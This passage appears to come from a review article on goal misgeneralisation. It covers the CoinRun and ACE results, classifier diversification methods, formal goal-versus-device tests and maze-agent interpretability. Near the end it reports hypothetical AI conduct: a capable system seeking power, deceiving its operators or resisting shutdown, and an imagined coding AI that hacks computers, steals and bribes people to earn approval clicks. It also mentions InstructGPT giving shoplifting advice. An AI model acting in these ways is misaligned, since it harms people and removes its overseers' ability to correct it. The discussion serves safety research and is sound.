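| Agent | Levels where it got the coin | Lead over always moving right |
|---|---|---|
| Program that always moves right | 55.50% | – |
| Ordinary agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE agent after one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

The ACE agent turned back for a coin that the ordinary agent left behind, so its goal had evidently changed. It still missed the coin in 28% of levels, although Armstrong and colleagues describe the CoinRun problem as solved. They don't report how an agent trained with real rewards on these levels would do, so it's unclear how many of the misses were avoidable. Only the ACE agents practised on levels with moved coins, which may explain part of their lead.

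ACE needs distinguishing levels, but it can use them without knowing the reward. This makes it useful when a developer can observe new situations but can't easily score the agent's behaviour in them. It also requires much less human input than having an expert take over during play, since one answer identifies the goal for every level.

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) presents a version for classifying images and text. Suppose every cow in the labelled pictures stands on grass and every camel on sand. The method trains two classifiers to label these pictures correctly. It also finds the unlabelled pictures in a new collection on which the two already disagree most, and trains them to disagree more confidently on those. Ideally, one classifier ends up using the animal and the other the ground, and a few labelled pictures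 from the new collection are enough to choose between them.

The developer has to estimate how often the two rules disagree in the unlabelled pictures. If the developer assumes they disagree on at least 10% of 1,000 pictures, the method trains the classifiers to disagree on about 100. In tests on six datasets, the version set to 10% beat all the others when the true share was 10%, but did less well as the share rose. The version set to 50% was best when the true share was 50% or more and did badly below that.

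Other methods of this kind have similar weaknesses. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) also trains several classifiers that disagree on unlabelled data. It was designed for cases such as a version of Waterbirds with no exceptions to the spurious correlation, where reweighting the groups can't help. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* found that the best learning algorithm for such methods depends on the unlabelled data, and that using the second-best one can lower accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. Training more classifiers to improve the chance that one was right didn't fix this.

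## How close is the parallel between classifiers and agents?

The two failures arise in much the same way. More than one rule works during training, the network's biases favour one of them, and a new situation shows which one it learned. A classifier then returns a wrong label, whereas an agent may carry out a long, skilful series of actions towards the wrong outcome. Researchers still disagree about whether such an agent has a goal or is just acting out of habit.

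### More than one rule fits the training data

A task is underspecified when many rules fit the training data equally well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) identified this as a reason models that pass their tests fail in use. Langosco and colleagues apply the idea to their CoinRun levels, where the result depends on whether the network learns the coin or the end of the level more easily.

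Shah, Varma and colleagues describe both cases with the same mathematics. A network is a function that turns an input x into an output y. For a classifier, x is an image and y is a label. For an agent, x is what it has observed so far and y is an action. Two settings of the network's parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, can both score well in training and still give different outputs in a new situation. Because both score well, which one training produces depends on the network's biases and on chance, such as the random starting parameters.

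Networks sometimes learn the wrong rule even when the data slightly favour the intended one. Waterbirds contains exceptions to its correlation, and so does Monster Gridworld, a small game from Shah, Varma and colleagues. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, and each shield destroys one monster on contact. Training episodes lasted 25 steps and monsters were nearly always around, so picking up shields usually made sense. The agent earned points for the apples it ate but none for the shields themselves, so its experience contained evidence about which mattered. But in episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps, which included stretches without monsters, didn't have this problem.

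This failure appeared in the unmodified game because the agent changed its own situation by destroying the monsters. Policy confounding also arises because an agent influences its future observations, which a classifier doesn't do.

Another difference is that agents may favour a proxy because it provides more frequent feedback, as the keys did in Keys and Chests. A classifier gets feedback on every training image, because each one has a label.

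### Goal or fixed rule?

Langosco and colleagues ask whether an agent that earns little reward in a new situation is still pursuing a goal. To decide, they compare two explanations of the path it takes. One is that the agent has a goal and mostly takes steps that lead to it. The other is that the agent is a "device", which follows a fixed rule for reacting to what it observes.

The probability of the path under each explanation is an average over all the candidate goals R or all the candidate rules d:

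p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d)

Here η is the weight each goal or rule gets before anyone sees the path. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if its reward in the new situation is low and, on average over the paths it takes, p_agent(τ) is larger than p_device(τ).

They tried this definition in a 20-by-20 grid. Every accessible square was a possible goal, with equal weight, and an agent took the shortest route to its goal apart from some random moves. A device chose its direction only by the type of square directly ahead (empty, wall, start or goal), also with some random moves. In the table, a smaller −log p means that the explanation makes the path more probable.

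| Path | −log p, goal | −log p, fixed rule | Probability that it has a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| To the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30.0 | 0.9999 |
| Random steps, then a memorised route if it comes across one | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| To the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The second row represents goal misgeneralisation. A goal makes those paths about eight million times as probable as a fixed rule does. The third row represents a loss of skill, and the formula correctly favours a fixed rule.

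Langosco and colleagues generated these paths with simple programs meant to imitate each kind of behaviour, not with trained agents. The test therefore shows that the formula can sort clear-cut examples, but not how it would classify the CoinRun agent. The researchers acknowledge that sensible weights for the possible goals are hard to choose and that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

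The result can also depend heavily on the list of rules. Suppose something moves straight along a row of an empty 20 by 20 grid to the right-hand edge. A quarter of the devices move right whenever the next square is empty, and they predict this path as well as any goal could. Only one of the 400 possible goals, the last square in that row, makes the path the single shortest route. A fixed rule is therefore about 100 times as probable as a goal. Walls that forced detours would make a goal more probable again, because a rule based only on the next square can't plan a route round them. By this definition, whether "move right" counts as pursuing a goal depends partly on the obstacles.

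### Skill and goal in a classifier

Langosco and colleagues separate an agent's skill, roughly its understanding of how the environment works, from its goal, roughly the reward it pursues. An agent can be good at jumping over pits wherever it is heading. The researchers argue that this separation is difficult to make for classifiers, and give the example of adversarial images, which someone has altered very slightly to make a classifier fail. When it fails, the classifier may be making a mistake, or it may be competently using a pattern that people can't see but that predicted the label in training.

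Shah, Varma and colleagues nevertheless count spurious correlations in image classifiers as goal misgeneralisation. They say a model is capable of a task if a little further training would make it do the task well, and has a goal if it already does the corresponding task well. Goal misgeneralisation then means that the model is capable of the intended task in the new situation but does a different one. On their account, the pneumonia networks had the goal of detecting the hospital, and the husky and wolf classifier had the goal of detecting snow.

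Last-layer retraining is a rough test of the first condition. It corrected most of the worst-group errors on Waterbirds for a pretrained network, so that network already had most of the skill it needed. The network trained only on biased pictures of cats and dogs still failed on most of its worst group after retraining, which looks more like a lack of skill.

The CoinRun agent is harder to classify. There are signs that such agents don't encode the coin, which suggests a lack of skill, but the ACE agent collected clearly more coins after relatively little further training. It remains open how much further training counts as "a little", and Shah, Varma and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional.

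The second condition is harder to apply to classifiers. The Waterbirds and pneumonia networks learned a mix of the intended rule and the shortcut, so neither "detect birds" nor "detect backgrounds" describes the Waterbirds network well.

The broader definition also covers models that are neither image classifiers nor trained by reinforcement learning. Shah, Varma and colleagues showed Gopher, a large language model, ten worked examples of arithmetic with two unknowns, in which the computer asked for each unknown's value before answering. Gopher then handled problems with one or three unknowns correctly, but when given 6 + 2, it asked for the value of 6. It had apparently learned to ask at least one question before answering, although its instructions were to answer once it knew all the values.

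### Does "goal" predict anything?

The best argument for talking about goals is that doing so helps predict what an agent will do. Shah, Varma and colleagues base their definition on the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for explaining a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had aims. Under this definition, the network need not contain anything that represents the goal.

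Brown and Young provide the strongest evidence for this approach. Elo ratings correctly predicted most of their agents' choices, even though the agents could have learned unrelated habits that formed a cycle, which Elo ratings can't represent. In such a cycle, the agents would choose a ring over a cross, a cross over a diamond, and a diamond over a ring.

The opposing view is that an agent may have learned which actions to take without learning a goal. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) calls "move right" an action-space proxy and suggests that agents learn it because the required actions are so simple. A footnote in *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* also distinguishes goals from policies. It suggests that training favours simple goals, but notes that a network's parameters encode a policy, and that one goal can go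 with both simple and complicated policies.

An agent that has learned a shortcut policy can behave differently from one that has learned a shortcut reward function. A shortcut policy maps observations directly to actions, such as running right whenever the way is clear. A shortcut reward function ranks outcomes, such as being at the end wall above being anywhere else. An agent trying to reach the end wall would change its actions if running right no longer led there.

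The CoinRun agent has been through such a test. When it could pass through the end wall, it kept running, which fits "move right" better than "reach the end". Jacob Hilton, who had studied how CoinRun agents process images, interpreted the 2021 experiments differently, saying the agent was "best described as trying to get to the end of the level". The critic, which assigned the highest value to the wall, is the closest thing in the network to a shortcut reward function, but it doesn't choose the actions.

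Even a useful goal can be hard to state. In Keys and Chests, Abdel Sadek and colleagues couldn't easily define the proxy goal, so they counted the keys an agent was carrying. At most three chests were within reach, so carrying more than three keys suggested that the agent was prioritizing keys too much.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope make the most general case against relying on goals in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They reject "goal realism", the view that an AI has a definite inner goal that explains its behaviour, and defend "goal reductionism", the view that networks learn many rules of thumb for different situations and that "goal" is a label people apply to the resulting behaviour. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about a frog that snaps at flies. Where small black dots are usually flies, a frog that aims at dots catches as many flies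 as one that aims at flies, so natural selection can't determine which the frog is aiming at. Belrose and Pope answer that there is no exact fact about what the frog is aiming at, and that evolution only has to produce the right behaviour in the situations the frog is likely to meet.

That answer removes a philosophical problem but leaves the practical one. It still matters whether the frog snaps at black pellets flicked past it. Likewise, the CoinRun agent misses the coin whether people call its behaviour a goal or a set of habits. The wording matters only when it leads to different predictions, as it did at the passable wall.

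### Inside the maze agent

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for a goal inside one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to steer a mouse to cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 by 5 region at the top right. A mouse that only went to the corner would often have missed the cheese, so the network also had to learn something about the cheese.

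Mini and colleagues ran the mouse in about 5,000 mazes where the cheese lay outside that region and the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances between the cheese, the corner and the point where the routes split predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after controlling for the length of the route, which suggests that the mouse responded to cheese that appeared close by on the screen. The researchers concluded that the mouse had at least two goals and that the layout of the maze affected which one it pursued.

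About halfway through the network, the researchers found 128 grids of numbers, each 16 by 16 and laid out like the maze. Eleven of the grids tracked the position of the cheese. In 200 mazes, the researchers replaced these eleven grids with ones recorded in another maze. The replacement changed the mouse's most likely move at the point of separation in 40% of cases if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% if it was in the same place.

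Mini and colleagues also redirected the mouse by setting a single number, out of 32,768 across all the grids, to a high value. The mouse then often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, though this worked less well for places far from its usual path to the top right. Changing all eleven grids that track the cheese had only a slightly stronger effect. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network probably has other ways of tracking it.

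If this mouse had only learned to move up and right, there would have been no cheese position to edit, so it had learned something closer to a goal than the CoinRun agent had. But it didn't pursue a single goal consistently. Dorn and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, also found that agents in a simpler environment generally pursued a mixture of goals, and the researchers often couldn't explain an agent's choice among them.

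These mixtures make the agents look more like the image classifiers. In both cases, a description that mentions only the shortcut exaggerates the failure.

### A correct reward and a low score

An agent with a badly specified reward, like the Tetris program, can behave badly and still score well, whereas an agent that misgeneralises its goal scores poorly on a correct reward. Developers can therefore often tell the two failures apart by measuring the training reward in the new situation.

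Shah, Varma and colleagues distinguish what the designers want, the reward they write down, and the goal that the agent's behaviour reveals. A badly specified reward differs from what the designers want, while in goal misgeneralisation the goal revealed by the agent's behaviour differs from the reward. The same distinction exists for classifiers. If someone had labelled cows on beaches as camels, the labels would be wrong, but the cow example assumes that every label is right.

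Sometimes nobody knows exactly what the training rewarded. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model trained on human ratings, gave detailed advice on shoplifting although its developers wanted it to be harmless. It might have learned to be informative from innocent questions and carried this over to harmful ones, which would be goal misgeneralisation. But the raters were told to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred such answers. Shah, Varma and colleagues list the case only as a possible example.

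The distinction is also less informative about the agent than it seems. Suppose the CoinRun developers had rewarded the agent for reaching the end of the level. Training on the same levels would have produced much the same agent, and people would have blamed the reward when the agent ignored a moved coin. But correcting the reward wouldn't have helped unless the developers had also added levels with the coin somewhere else.

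### Does more skill make the failure worse?

Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous than a loss of skill. An incompetent agent can cause accidents, but a capable one with the wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad situations. They add that a highly advanced system might seek power, deceive its operators or stop them from shutting it down because doing so would serve its goal.

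Shah, Varma and colleagues illustrate the concern with an imaginary AI that writes software. People approve its useful changes by clicking a button, and it learns to pursue the clicks. As long as writing good code is the best way to get them, it behaves as intended. Once it is capable enough, it breaks into other computers, steals money and bribes people to click. The researchers call this story quite implausible, but they know of no technical reason that rules out a catastrophe of this kind.

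Most of the small environments can't test the argument because nothing very bad can happen in them. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, suggest comparing an agent's results with what would have happened without it. Their work concerns badly specified objectives, but the comparison is useful here too. A CoinRun agent that misses the coin earns zero, the same as if nobody had played, so the only loss is a missed benefit. The agent that followed a misleading partner did worse than an agent that stood still, because its environment penalised wrong moves. Marklund and colleagues would not call every such loss catastrophic, because they measure the degree of catastrophe by how far an agent undoes what human activity and other favourable conditions have provided.

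One small experiment does show damage growing with skill. In Tree Gridworld, also from Shah, Varma and colleagues, an agent earns a point for each tree it chops down, and trees grow back faster when more are standing. The environment never resets, and the agent keeps learning throughout. At first it rarely managed to chop a tree, so nearly all ten were usually standing. As it improved, its reward rose, but then it cut down every tree in most copies of the environment and earned almost nothing for a long time. It eventually learned to leave enough trees standing. In a version where trees couldn't grow back once the last one was gone, the agent never recovered.

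This supports the argument that an unskilled agent can be safer than a skilled one with the wrong goal. It also shows that further learning can correct the mistake if the damage is reversible. But an agent in the game has no way to deceive anyone or resist being shut down, so the game can't show whether an agent would learn to do either.

How likely training is to produce a dangerous goal is a separate question. Belrose and Pope object to inferring that it is likely just because so many dangerous goals fit the training data. They cite a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples, even though almost all the functions that fit those examples give wrong answers to other sums. But the spurious features in photographs and games show that a network's biases can also favour the wrong rule. A developer can't predict whether a network will learn the right rule by counting the rules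 that fit. Shah, Varma and colleagues note that many of their own examples are little help in predicting this either, because they designed them to fail.
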